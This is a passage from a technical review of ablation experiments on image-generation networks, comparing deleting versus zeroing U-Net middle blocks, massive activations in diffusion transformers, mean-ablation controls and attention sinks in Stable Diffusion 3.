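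The range quoted earlier from Roy's abstract, 25.6% to 128.3%, doesn't match the results and conclusion, which give 23.5% to 153.8%. Neither end of the abstract's range appears in the table, and Roy doesn't explain the difference. Roy's ranking of the layer groups also puts both the late decoder (121.9%) and the middle encoder (86.3%) in second place. Roy retrained the model from five random starting points, but the layer ablations are not among the measurements listed as stable, so we don't know whether the middle would come first in every run.

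The table also covers only one noise level, $t=300$. Under the cosine noise schedule that Roy used, $\bar\alpha_t$ is about 0.79 at that timestep, so the face is still clearly visible in the input. At $t=900$ the input is close to pure noise, and the middle block might matter more or less there. Roy calls the bottleneck explanation a hypothesis and says that firm causal claims would need further experiments, but still expects the importance of the middle layers to hold in other diffusion architectures.

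### Deleting the middle of Stable Diffusion

*BK-SDM* tests that expectation, although its purpose was to make Stable Diffusion smaller and faster. Like Roy's, the middle stage of Stable Diffusion has two residual blocks with an attention block between them. The researchers deleted all three blocks from version 1.4 and, without retraining, used the remaining network at all 25 denoising steps to generate images for 30,000 captions from the COCO photograph collection. The deletion removed 97 million of the U-Net's 859.5 million parameters, or 11.3%.

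Along with the small rise in FID mentioned earlier, the Inception Score fell 12%, from 36.76 to 32.33. This score is higher when a classifier can confidently identify what each image shows and the set includes a wide variety of things. The researchers call the impact minor and write that quality doesn't noticeably degrade for many prompts. The drop in Inception Score is perhaps larger than that wording suggests, but the model plainly still works.

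They also deleted the middle from version 2.1-base and this time retrained the network for 50,000 iterations on 220,000 captioned images. Part of the training signal came from distillation, in which the smaller network learns to imitate the intact one's outputs and internal features. They built three compact models, Base, Small and Tiny, from each version. Base keeps the middle but has fewer blocks in the other stages. Small also lacks the middle, and Tiny lacks both the middle and the two neighbouring 8×8 stages, so no part of it works below 16×16.

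| Network | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1.4, intact | 13.05 | 36.76 | 0.2958 |
| v1.4, no middle, not retrained | 15.60 | 32.33 | not reported |
| v1.4 Base, retrained | 15.76 | 33.79 | 0.2878 |
| v1.4 Small, retrained | 16.98 | 31.68 | 0.2677 |
| v1.4 Tiny, retrained | 17.12 | 30.09 | 0.2653 |
| v2.1-base, intact | 13.93 | 35.93 | 0.3075 |
| v2.1-base, no middle, retrained | 14.84 | 37.29 | 0.3093 |
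| v2.1 Base, retrained | 15.85 | 31.70 | 0.2868 |
| v2.1 Small, retrained | 16.61 | 31.73 | 0.2901 |
| v2.1 Tiny, retrained | 15.68 | 31.64 | 0.2897 |

Version 2.1 scored slightly better than the intact model on two of three measures after its middle block was deleted and the rest was retrained, but this does not show that the deletion helped.

The intact model had no such extra training. A fair control would retrain it on the same images. The comparison still shows that a text-to-image U-Net can work without this block.

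The step from Base to Small again isolates the effect of removing the middle block, this time in networks that are already thinner. In version 1.4 the CLIP score falls from 0.2878 to 0.2677, so the images match their prompts less well. In version 2.1 it rises a little. The FID differences are hard to interpret because *BK-SDM* notes that FID fluctuated more than the other scores during training. The step from Small to Tiny does little harm in version 1.4 and no clear harm in version 2.1, even though Tiny lacks the whole 8×8 level, which includes the narrowest part of the network.

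Participants preferred the intact model's image to the version 1.4 Small model's image for the same prompt in 428 of 630 comparisons (67.9%). A modest change in FID can therefore accompany a loss that people notice. Small lacks many blocks besides the middle, so this result doesn't measure what the middle contributes.

The researchers also removed the residual and attention blocks of version 1.4 one at a time and scored the results on 5,000 prompts. Where a block's input and output had different numbers of channels, they replaced it with an interpolation between channels so that later layers still received input in a usable shape. Removing blocks from the innermost stages had relatively little effect, as did removing the second residual-and-attention pair in each downward stage.

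Larger removals support the same conclusion. The researchers used several automatic criteria to cut the U-Net to about 490 million parameters. A criterion based on weight magnitude removed important outer blocks, and FID rose above 150. One based on gradients removed only inner blocks, and after retraining with distillation that network had an FID of 16.73 and a CLIP score of 0.2749. Their own Small design, which spreads its cuts across the network, had 16.83 and 0.2668 after the same retraining. Removing only inner blocks therefore did at least as well at a similar number of parameters.

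But the effect of removing several blocks isn't simply the sum of the effects of removing each one. When the researchers chose which blocks to remove by how little the CLIP score fell without each one, they removed too many attention blocks, and the retrained network had an FID of 21.86 and a CLIP score of 0.2283. One explanation is that the attention blocks are redundant with one another.

### Zeroing an output and deleting a block

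Roy describes the removal as "complete removal of layer outputs", which most likely means replacing them with zeros. Deleting the middle stage of Stable Diffusion is a different operation. The stage's input and output have the same shape, so once it is gone, its input simply passes to the next stage. The difference matters because the blocks in question have residual connections. Write $h$ for the features that arrive at the middle and $F(h)$ for what the middle adds to them:

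| | Passed on to the decoder | If $h = 10$ and $F(h) = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | $h + F(h)$ | 11 |
| Block deleted | $h$ | 10 |
| Output set to zero | $0$ | 0 |

Deleting the middle block removes only what the block adds, while zeroing its output removes everything the decoder receives by that route, including the results of all the earlier downward stages. Zeroing may also give the decoder a value that never occurred in training. Deletion isn't an ablation by the definition used so far, because the value it substitutes still carries information about the current input. *BK-SDM* therefore shows that Stable Diffusion can function without the middle block's computation, but not that the decoder can function without the 8×8 features. The same network could lose little from deletion and a lot from zeroing.

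The measures also differ. Roy compared noise estimates after one pass, which doesn't show how the finished faces would have looked. FID and the Inception Score evaluate finished images without accounting for the seed that produced each one, so deleting the middle block of Stable Diffusion could have changed the content of many images without much effect on either score. The report on deleting the block from version 1.4 includes no CLIP score, which would have detected at least the changes that conflict with the prompt.

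Differences between the networks may explain some of the gap. Roy's model has attention only at 16×16 and 8×8, so it has fewer places where distant parts of a face can exchange information, and losing one may do more damage. Stable Diffusion has attention at 64×64, 32×32 and 16×16 on both the downward and the upward path. It was also trained on over two billion image-text pairs, while Roy's model was trained on 2,000 images per dataset. It is unclear which difference matters most, but the effect of what replaces the middle block would be easy to test. One could pass the block's input through unchanged in Roy's model, and set the block's output to zero (or better, to its average at each timestep) in Stable Diffusion.

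There may be redundancy at the 8×8 level too. In a separate test, *BK-SDM* set the features from individual skip connections to zero and found the model very robust to losing the inner ones. The features that enter the middle block also bypass it through a skip connection, so the decoder receives two closely related versions of them. Deleting the middle block leaves both routes carrying those features, and zeroing an inner skip connection leaves the version that went through the middle block. Neither test shows what happens when the decoder receives neither version. Tiny's decoder receives neither, but its other layers could have learned to compensate during retraining.

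### Inner layers in other U-Nets

Kim, Choi and Park (2022), in *Cut Inner Layers*, had found much the same pattern a year earlier in generative adversarial networks. They tested models including Pix2Pix, which turns an outline drawing of a shoe into a photograph, or a labelled plan of a building front into a picture of it. Its U-Net shrinks the image to a single location, a far narrower middle than Stable Diffusion's. They removed 25%, 50% or 75% of the filters (each of which produces one channel) from one layer at a time, starting with those that had the smallest weights. FID stayed close to the original even after removing 75% of the filters from any one of the five innermost layers. Doing the same to the outer layers caused substantial damage.

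Kim and colleagues then removed the innermost layers and retrained the network. The middle is 2×2 without the innermost pair of layers and 4×4 without the innermost two pairs.

| Pix2Pix generator | Parameters | FID, shoes | FID, building fronts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact (1×1 middle) | 54.4M | 29.0 | 115.3 |
| 2×2 middle | 41.8M | 28.3 | 107.9 |
| 4×4 middle | 29.2M | 29.7 | 108.7 |

The ablation removed nearly half the parameters but hardly changed FID on the shoe dataset, whereas removing 2% of the filters from every layer raised it to 59.3. The improvement on the building-front dataset is less informative than it looks, because that dataset has only about 500 images and FID is unreliable for small samples.

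Kim and colleagues attribute this result to the underlying structure that input and output share. The outline of the shoe is already in the drawing, and the outer skip connections can carry it to the output. Denoising is similar in that the input contains the noise to be estimated at each location. But a text-to-image model must also determine a layout that is barely present in the input at first, which a drawing-to-photo network never has to do. The GAN result therefore makes the finding in Stable Diffusion less surprising, but we can't use it to draw conclusions about the early denoising steps.

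A video model seems to show the reverse of the pattern in Pix2Pix and Stable Diffusion. In *Individual Content and Motion Dynamics Preserved Pruning for Video Diffusion Models*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied SF-V, which turns a still image into a short video in a single denoising step. They replaced each block of its U-Net in turn with a connection that passes the input on unchanged, or with a single convolution where the number of channels didn't match. They scored 1,200 videos with FVD, the video counterpart of FID. Removing low-resolution layers raised FVD significantly, and removing high-resolution layers raised it less.

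The layers that mattered most for motion, however, were outside the middle block, in the third downward stage and the second upward stage, one level above the lowest resolution. When either set was removed, the videos showed only subtle motion. Wu and colleagues then deleted the middle block, the last downward stage and the first upward stage, and thinned out the high-resolution stages. This reduced the U-Net from 1,525 million parameters to 941 million. After retraining, its FVD was 198.13, compared with 166.26 for the intact model, and its scores for smoothness and amount of motion were about the same. Wu and colleagues conclude that deeper layers are crucial for motion, although the three stages they deleted were the deepest.

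Two features of the experiment could have made some layers look more important than they are. SF-V works in one step, so no later step can correct the effect of a missing block. If the substitute convolutions had untrained weights, they would also scramble the features, causing damage beyond that of removing the block. Interpolating between channels, as in the Stable Diffusion study, avoids much of this problem.

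In *Cross-Resolution Diffusion Models via Network Pruning*, Ren, Zhu and Wang (2026) remove individual weights from SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion with a U-Net. They set the smallest weights to zero and use a search to choose what proportion of weights to remove from each of the downward, middle and upward blocks, aiming for the highest ImageReward score.

| Model and image size | Downward | Middle | Upward |
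|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, 1024×1024 | 29.5% | 19.4% | 23.6% |
| SDXL, 512×512 | 39.7% | 43.4% | 38.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, 480×360 | 65.1% | 13.8% | 27.1% |

The middle block lost the smallest share of its weights in two of the three cases and the largest in the third. Changing only the image size of SDXL moved it between these extremes. If these proportions reflect importance, the middle block's importance depends on the input, and a single figure for the block would not show this.

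They are weak evidence about necessity, however. Small weights are the ones a block is most likely to be able to spare, so losing a fifth or even two fifths of them is far from losing the block. Ren and colleagues also don't use the pruned network alone. At each step they combine its output $z^P$ with the output $z^D$ of the intact network:

$$z = k\,z^P + (1-k)\,z^D$$

With their usual $k = 1.5$, this exaggerates the change that pruning makes. On SDXL at 512×512, a size the model handles badly, the whole procedure reduced FID from 83.8 to 37.9. Evidently, some weights that are useful at SDXL's training size are harmful at 512×512. But the intact middle block still takes part in every step, so the experiment can't show what SDXL would do without it.

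### Steering the image from the middle

Researchers have had much success controlling images from the middle block of the U-Net, which seems odd if Stable Diffusion can do without it. Kwon and colleagues (2023) named the activations there "h-space" and looked for directions in it that correspond to meaningful changes. Adding one of these directions to the activations might make a face smile, for example. Roy cites this work as having found semantic directions that can be used to manipulate attributes. These results don't necessarily show that the middle block determines what the image means.

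An edit of this kind adds a direction $v$ to the features that the decoder receives from the middle of the network, so the decoder gets $h + F(h) + v$. If the middle block were deleted, one could still add $v$ at the same point, and the decoder would get $h + v$. The edit steers the output through the later layers' response to $v$, and those layers remain after the deletion. H-space is a location in the network, and deleting the middle block removes a computation just before it.

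Editing a component can change an image even if the network barely needs that component. Suppose the brightness of an image is $y = s + m$, where $s$ comes through a skip connection and lies between 0 and 10, and $m$ comes from the middle block and always lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Removing $m$ changes the brightness by at most 0.1, which nobody would notice, but setting $m$ to 5 changes it by about 5. Removal measures how much the network loses without the values $m$ normally takes, whereas an edit can test how later layers respond to a value $m$ never takes on its own. An edit is therefore evidence that changing the middle block is sufficient to alter the image, given the rest of the network, but it is weak evidence about whether the network normally relies on the middle block for that attribute.

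A network can also depend on a component that doesn't encode any image attribute. In the earlier example, setting the constant component $c$ to zero breaks the network, but because $c$ is constant, it can't encode whether a face is smiling.

Sparse autoencoders provide some further evidence about where concepts appear. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, in the hope that each entry will correspond to something recognizable. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses a single dictionary for several blocks of a U-Net and for all denoising steps, so that the blocks' contributions to a concept such as "horse" or "train" can be compared. For most concepts, down.2.1, a block on the downward path, contributed the most. Its share generally fell as denoising went on, while the shares of the middle block and of up.0.1, on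 the upward path, grew.

The features also changed within a block. In down.2.1, the average overlap among the five features that best represent a concept fell from 0.746 to 0.485 during denoising. Features for "horse" and "airplane" in that block were active early and then faded, and others in up.0.1 took their place. Ablating the middle block at one denoising step might therefore affect a concept that ablating it at another step would not.

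The middle block's share of activation can grow without the block becoming more active, since *SharedSAE* also finds that activations in down.2.1 decay over time. A large share doesn't mean that a block is necessary, either. The results do fit the deletion experiments in one respect. If much of the information about a concept is already present on the downward path, it can reach the decoder through skip connections even without the middle block.

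One could test whether an edit needs the middle block's own computation by finding a direction for "smile" in the intact network, deleting the block, and adding the same direction again. If the face still smiles, the edit depends on the decoder, not the block. If it doesn't, the block may have been producing features the edit needs, or deleting it may have shifted the activations so far that the old direction no longer works. Fitting a new direction in the altered network would help distinguish these explanations.

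## Massive activations in diffusion transformers

Diffusion transformers have no narrow middle, but in several widely used models, one or two channels of the residual stream hold values far larger than the rest. When researchers set these channels to zero, the images still match the prompt but lose texture and fine detail, which suggests that the channels produce the detail. But these channels are normally never zero. In language models, which have similar activations, setting them to zero and setting them to their mean gave opposite results.

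### A few very large channels

*Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (Gan, Tu and colleagues, 2025) calls an activation (a single value inside the network) massive if it is about 100 times as large as the median in its feature map. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, all the massive activations are in channel 676 of 2,432. In Flux, they are in channels 154 and 1446 of 3,072. In both models, they appear at every position in the image, whatever the image shows. Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a U-Net, doesn't have them.

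Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Activations Are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers*, investigated where massive activations come from. Stable Diffusion 3 has one massive channel, number 810 out of 1,536. The gate on each block's output has a separate value for every channel and peaks at channel 810, so it greatly amplifies the output there before it joins the residual stream. The gate depends on both the timestep and the prompt, but the prompt makes almost no difference. The activation stayed at around 150 over 1,000 prompts, but it changed with the timestep, rising steadily as sampling moved from noise towards a finished image.

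The value in such a channel therefore combines a large constant offset, a gradual change over the denoising steps, and some variation between positions in the image. Setting the channel to zero removes all three.

Whether the variation between positions carries any information is disputed. Gan and colleagues first argued that it carries little, because it is small compared with the channel's mean:

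| Channel, ranked by average size | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | −44.51 ± 0.50 | 40.66 ± 3.99 |
| 2nd | 2.03 ± 1.39 | −31.62 ± 8.50 |
| 10th | −0.18 ± 2.36 | −0.41 ± 3.16 |

Comparing a channel's variation with its mean is a poor guide to how much information it carries, though, because adding 1,000 to the channel at every position would make the variation look negligible without erasing any information. In absolute terms, the massive channel of Stable Diffusion 3.5 varies less than an ordinary channel, but both massive channels of Flux vary more. A follow-up paper, *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), revises the earlier view and finds that the massive channels contain useful spatial cues.

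Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, found such cues too. They sorted the image positions in a version of Flux into two clusters by their values in the 12 largest channels. At the best layer, the clusters matched the outline of the main subject with an average overlap of about 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match. The 12 smallest channels reached about 0.2. So the largest channels contain information about the layout of the image, although this doesn't show that later blocks use it.

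### Setting the channels to zero

To find out what the massive activations do, Gan and colleagues set the massive channel to zero in the output of a single block of Stable Diffusion 3 and ran the remaining blocks as usual. (The channel is numbered 810 in most of the paper but 293 in the appendix on this experiment.) They compared the resulting images with those of the intact model, using two scores for the quality of local detail and two for agreement with the prompt, CLIP score and BLIP score, which both come from models trained to match images with text.

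| Score | Intended to measure | Wins for the zeroed model | Wins for the intact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | prompt agreement | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| BLIP score | prompt agreement | 46.2% | 53.8% |
| HPS-v2.1 | local detail | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| LAION-Aesthetics | local detail | 7.8% | 92.2% |

The example images from the zeroed model keep their objects, colours and layout, but eyes, hair and textures are visibly worse. When Gan and colleagues zeroed the same number of randomly chosen ordinary channels as a control, the images hardly changed. They conclude that massive activations drive the synthesis of local detail and have little influence on what the image shows. The 2026 follow-up reaches the same conclusion, but it isn't independent confirmation because it reports the same win rates for prompt agreement.

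HPS-v2.1 and LAION-Aesthetics estimate how much people would like an image as a whole, so poor contrast or unnatural colours would lower the scores as well as lost detail. A win rate also doesn't show how large the difference is. The zeroed model would lose every comparison even if zeroing the channel lowered each image's score by a barely noticeable amount. The example images clearly show a loss of detail, but the scores can't rule out other losses.

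A bigger problem with the control is that the random channels aren't matched for magnitude. Zeroing a channel with a value of 150 changes it by 150, while zeroing an ordinary channel changes it by perhaps 1. In Stable Diffusion 3, the control is a single random channel, so it mainly shows that the model tolerates a small change to one of its 1,536 channels. It can't show whether the damage comes from losing the massive channel's function or just from the size of the change.

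The timing of the damage is also ambiguous. The massive activation is largest near the end of sampling, when the model is mostly filling in detail. Gan and colleagues suggest that the model uses the timestep to strengthen these channels when detail is needed. But zeroing the channel also makes the largest change at those late steps, when the layout is mostly settled and detail is the main thing left to damage. Almost any component that grew toward the end of sampling might therefore seem responsible for detail.

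Zeroing more channels in more places gives a different result. Turri and colleagues zeroed the largest channels at every layer and denoising step in five models, including three versions of Flux, and prompt agreement fell sharply along with image quality. Zeroing the same number of the smallest channels did little, but that control is even less well matched than a random one. These results don't contradict the experiment that changed a single channel after one block, but they show that its finding about prompt agreement applies to a particular ablation and may not hold for large channels in general.

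### How one channel can rescale all the others

A massive channel could affect detail without carrying any information about it. Before each attention or feed-forward operation, a diffusion transformer normalizes the values at each image position, dividing them by a measure of their overall size. One very large value can dominate that measure.

Suppose that 1,535 of the 1,536 channels have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and the remaining one holds 150. The root mean square of all the channels is then

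$$\sqrt{\frac{1535 + 150^2}{1536}} \approx 3.96$$

Normalization divides every channel by the root mean square, 3.96, so an ordinary value of 1 becomes 0.25. Layer normalization also subtracts the mean, but the mean here is only about 0.1, so this makes almost no difference. If the large channel is set to zero, the root mean square falls to almost exactly 1, and an ordinary value of 1 stays at 1.

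| | Large channel | Ordinary channel | Divided by | Ordinary channel after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 150 | 1 | 3.96 | 0.25 |
| Large channel zeroed | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Zeroing one channel has made the input from every other channel about four times as large, but training fitted the next operation's weights to the smaller values. Attention compares positions by multiplying pairs of such values, so its scores could grow about sixteenfold unless the model has a separate normalization step. The lost detail might therefore come from this rescaling, even if the massive channel contains no information about eyes or hair.

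This calculation is only an illustration, because the ordinary channels of Stable Diffusion 3 may not have a variance of 1, and the effect depends heavily on how large they are compared with the massive one. With the value of −44.5 from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 2,431 other channels of variance 1, zeroing the massive channel would make the others only about 1.35 times larger. Later blocks may also rebuild some of the missing value, because massive activations occur throughout the network. But the mechanism is the same rescaling that Rushing and Nanda found in language models.

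Some indirect evidence suggests that the channel's effect on scale matters more than its own value. Gan and colleagues found that massive activations are much smaller after the block normalizes its input and applies its learned scale and shift. Attention then receives a fairly modest value from the massive channel, but normalization has still divided the other channels by a number that the massive channel made larger.

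A direct test would be to zero the channel but keep dividing by the number from the intact run, so that the other channels reach the next operation at their usual size. If the detail came back, rescaling had caused the loss. If it didn't, the network depends on the channel's value for some other reason.

At full size, these channels help a diffusion transformer generate images, but they interfere when researchers use the model to find matching points in two photographs, such as the left ear of two different cats. The usual method compares the feature vectors at two positions by the angle between them. In the example above, two positions with unrelated ordinary channels would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.94, because both have 150 in the same channel. The 2026 follow-up by Gan and colleagues reduced the dominance of the massive channels and kept a normalized copy of their spatial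 pattern, which raised the share of correctly matched points on one benchmark from 29.9% to 64.7%.

### Zero against the mean

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared setting massive activations to zero with setting them to their mean over 100 other texts, a comparison missing from the work on images. In LLaMA2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, up to four activations reach magnitudes in the hundreds or thousands, while the median is about 0.2. These activations appear in two fixed channels, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Sun and colleagues replaced them in the layer where they first emerge. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and average accuracy on five sets of questions.

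| Model | Replacement | Perplexity on WikiText | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | none | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | none | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting four activations to zero destroyed the model's performance, but fixing them at their means had almost no effect. These activations have to be large, without having to vary with the text. They work as a fixed offset, or bias, like the constant component $c$ in the earlier example. With zero ablation alone, one might have concluded that they hold much of the model's information about language. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in CLIP's image encoder, where zeroing the two largest activations significantly reduced accuracy and setting them to their means had a negligible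 effect.

They also tested whether a model has to have massive activations at all. They trained a version of GPT-2 with extra learned parameters that supply a bias directly to the attention operation. It performed as well as the standard version and developed no massive activations. The trained LLaMA2 models depend on their massive activations, but a model that gets the bias in another way can do without them. (The bias works by drawing attention to particular tokens, which the section on attention sinks takes up.)

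These results may not carry over to diffusion transformers, where massive activations fill a whole channel at every position instead of appearing at only a few tokens, as they do in language models. Sun and colleagues distinguish massive activations from "outlier features", which are channels that are large at most tokens, and found that the two didn't overlap in LLaMA2. The pattern in diffusion transformers looks more like an outlier feature, and Sun and colleagues didn't test whether outlier features also act as constants.

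Because the massive channel grows during sampling, a mean replacement in a diffusion model could use one average for all timesteps or a separate one for each. Comparing these with zero would separate the three parts of the channel's value:

| Replacement | Keeps the offset | Keeps the change over timesteps | Keeps the variation between positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | no | no | no |
| One mean for all timesteps | yes | no | no |
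| A separate mean for each timestep | yes | yes | no |

If images kept their detail when the massive channel's values were replaced with their mean at each timestep, the channel would be acting as a bias that varies with the timestep, and local detail would have to come from elsewhere. If the detail disappeared, the channel's variation between positions would matter, as expected if the channel drives detail at each position. No published study appears to have tried this on the massive channels of a diffusion transformer. Gan and colleagues report only the results of zeroing them.

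The closest experiment concerns a different component. *TSGate* (2026) adds a learned bias to the attention layers of a diffusion transformer. The bias depends only on the timestep, so it can't carry information about the prompt. With the weights fixed, *TSGate* changes this bias in three ways and measures the effect on DPG, a score for how well images follow detailed prompts.

| Change to the bias | Change in DPG score |
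|---|---|
| Set to zero | −42.8 |
| Set to its mean over the 50 steps | −0.9 (interval includes zero) |
| Same values in reverse order | −2.6 (interval −4.3 to −1.0) |

Setting the bias to zero made the model far worse at following prompts, even though the bias contains no information about them. Replacing the bias with the mean instead avoided almost all of that loss. The bias is not a massive activation, but this result shows that a diffusion transformer can respond as differently to zero and the mean as a language model does. The reversed-order result also suggests that wrong timestep information may harm the network more than no timestep information.

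### Copying values from another prompt

Copying a channel's values from a run with a different prompt also avoids the problems with setting them to zero. If the values come from the same layer and timestep, they should be about the right size, so normalization should cause much less trouble. Turri and colleagues did this with pairs of prompts, using the same starting noise for both. They copied the largest channels from one run into the other, at the positions covered by the main subject, and the resulting images combined features of both prompts. They conclude that massive activations carry the meaning of the prompt, nearly the opposite of what Gan and colleagues concluded.

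The difference is largely about which channels count as massive. The settings that worked best copied 1,024 channels in four of the models and 512 in the fifth. Flux has 3,072 channels, so 1,024 is a third of them, but only two are massive by the stricter definition. The massive channel in Stable Diffusion 3 has nearly the same average value for every prompt, so copying that channel alone would probably change very little.

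Turri and colleagues also tried copying the same number of the smallest channels. Their main score multiplies how well the image matches one prompt by how well it matches the other, so it is high only when the image reflects both.

| Model | Largest channels | Smallest channels |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 44.1 | 42.3 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 42.5 | 38.8 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 41.7 | 41.2 |
| Qwen-Image | 44.5 | 31.5 |
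| SANA1.5 | 41.0 | 40.2 |

In Qwen-Image, the largest channels worked clearly better than the smallest. In the other four models, the smallest channels did nearly as well, so information about the prompt seems to be spread over much of the residual stream. The experiment is good evidence that a large set of channels can transfer part of one image into another, but it doesn't show that this ability is specific to the massive ones.

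### Steering away from a damaged model

Gan and colleagues turned their ablation into a method for improving images, called Detail Guidance. At each denoising step they run the network twice, once intact and once with the massive channels zeroed after a chosen block. They then push the estimate away from the damaged one:

$$\hat{D} = D_{\text{intact}} + w\,(D_{\text{intact}} - D_{\text{zeroed}})$$

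With $w = 1$, if the intact network estimates 10 for some value and the damaged one estimates 8, the sampler uses 12. Classifier-free guidance works in the same way, but pushes away from the estimate made without the prompt. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 3:

| Guidance | CLIP score | BLIP score | HPS-v2.1 | LAION-Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.11 | 66.74 | 21.84 | 5.58 |
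| Detail Guidance | 24.15 | 76.52 | 28.65 | 6.01 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 26.64 | 87.01 | 28.23 | 5.80 |
| Both | 26.25 | 86.32 | 29.87 | 6.03 |

The method clearly works, but this only shows that the damaged model is worse in a useful direction. It doesn't show that massive activations drive detail, even though steering away from a model that has lost detail should add it. Suppose the intact model's images are slightly blurred and the damage blurs them further. Steering away from the damaged model will then sharpen them, whether the damage removed information about texture or rescaled 1,535 other channels.

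Other kinds of damage can serve the same purpose. Gan and colleagues took the general idea from autoguidance, which steers generation away from the output of a smaller or less thoroughly trained version of the model. Other methods alter the attention maps or skip whole blocks. Autoguidance is not evidence that the missing training steps had a special role in producing detail.

Detail Guidance also seems to change more than detail. Without classifier-free guidance, it raised the BLIP score by almost ten points, although zeroing the channel was supposed to leave prompt agreement nearly unchanged. This may simply be because sharper objects are easier to recognize. On ImageNet, Detail Guidance improved the FID of a class-conditional model from 9.52 to 5.77, but recall, which measures how much of the variety in real images the model covers, fell from 0.63 to 0.55. This suggests that the method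 makes images more typical as well as more detailed.

The 2026 follow-up adds a comparison that appears to favour the massive channels. When Gan and colleagues built the damaged model from random channels instead, HPS-v2.1 rose only from 21.84 to 23.42. With massive channels and a fixed amount of suppression it reached 27.16, and with suppression that grew during sampling it reached 28.65. (The 2025 paper had already reported 28.65 for plain zeroing, and the follow-up doesn't explain why a fixed amount now does worse.)

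But the random channels again have smaller activations. Zeroing them barely changes the estimate, so $D_{\text{intact}} - D_{\text{zeroed}}$ is small and the guidance has little to amplify. A fairer comparison would raise $w$ for the random channels until both methods changed the estimate by the same amount.

The follow-up also suppresses massive activations only at selected positions, such as those covering a face. This improves detail there and leaves the rest of the image largely unchanged. Gan and colleagues take this as evidence that the channels control detail position by position. But rescaling alone would probably produce much the same result, because the network normalizes each position separately, so zeroing the channels at the face positions rescales only the values there.

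## Attention sinks in image generators

In language models, massive activations act as a bias by drawing attention to particular tokens. A token is called an attention sink if it receives far more attention than its content seems to justify. Blocking the sinks of a language model that writes from left to right ruins its output. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) blocked the strongest sinks in Stable Diffusion 3, a diffusion transformer. The images changed visibly but matched their prompts as well as before, so whether the sinks are necessary depends on whether the goal is to preserve the image or to match the prompt.

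### How sinks work

An attention head scores every pair of tokens, and a function called softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Write $A_{i,j}$ for the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. The incoming attention mass of token $j$ is the average weight it receives from all $N$ tokens:

$$m_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_{i,j}$$

The masses add up to 1, so if attention were spread evenly, each of the $N$ tokens would have a mass of $1/N$. Sinks are the few tokens whose mass is far above $1/N$.

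The usual explanation, which *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) credits to Xiao and colleagues, is that a head's attention weights must sum to one even when no token is relevant. The excess weight goes to a token that every other token can attend to. If that token contributes little to the head's output, the head is effectively switched off.

This makes it tricky to interpret what happens when a researcher blocks a sink. Suppose a head gives the sink a weight $a$, the sink contributes a value $v$, and the other tokens together contribute an average value $u$. The head's output is $av + (1-a)u$. Masking the sink forces its weight to zero, and softmax then scales up the other weights until they add up to 1 again, so the output becomes $u$. Setting the sink's value to zero leaves all the weights alone. With $a = 0.8$ and $u = 10$:

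| | Intact | Sink masked | Sink's value set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink contributes nothing ($v=0$) | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Sink contributes something ($v=5$) | 6 | 10 | 2 |

In the first row, the sink contributes nothing to the output, but masking it makes the output five times as large because the sink's attention goes to the other tokens. Masking a sink can therefore do harm without removing any information, as can zeroing a massive channel.

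In autoregressive language models, which generate text from left to right, the sink is typically the first token, which all later tokens can attend to. Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, masked the strongest sink in every head of one such model, Llama-3.1-8B, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 85% to 2%. The trained model therefore depends on its sink, but the mechanism that produces the sink seems to be replaceable. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, trace the sink to three interacting components, and models built with any one of the three left out still develop a sink.

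### Masking the sinks of Stable Diffusion 3

In Stable Diffusion 3, text and image tokens share the same attention operation, so either kind can become a sink. Wu and Summa generated images for the 553 prompts of GenEval, a benchmark about objects and their number, colour and position. They used 20 denoising steps and the same seeds with and without the intervention. They measured incoming mass in an early, a middle and a late layer (6, 12 and 18), separately for each head and step, so a different token could be the sink each time.

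At layer 12, the top sink takes about 9.5% of a head's attention on average. The sequence has more than 4,200 tokens, so this is about 400 times an even share. The top sink takes 1.9% at layer 6 and 5.1% at layer 18. The first token of the sequence is almost never the top sink. In a separate count, 47,999 of 48,000 recorded sinks were text tokens, though Wu and Summa note that averaging over all tokens, most of which belong to the image, favours text. They don't identify which words or padding tokens act as sinks.

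They then masked the sinks by subtracting 10,000 from their scores before the softmax, which reduced their mass to less than 0.001%. These are the changes relative to the intact model:

| Masked in each head | CLIP score (95% interval) | HPS-v2 | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sink, layer 12 | −0.0005 (−0.0017 to +0.0007) | +0.0003 | 0.189 |
| Top sink, layers 6, 12 and 18 | +0.0009 (−0.0001 to +0.0020) | +0.0001 | 0.242 |
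| Top five sinks, layer 12 | +0.0011 (+0.0003 to +0.0020) | −0.0020 | 0.314 |

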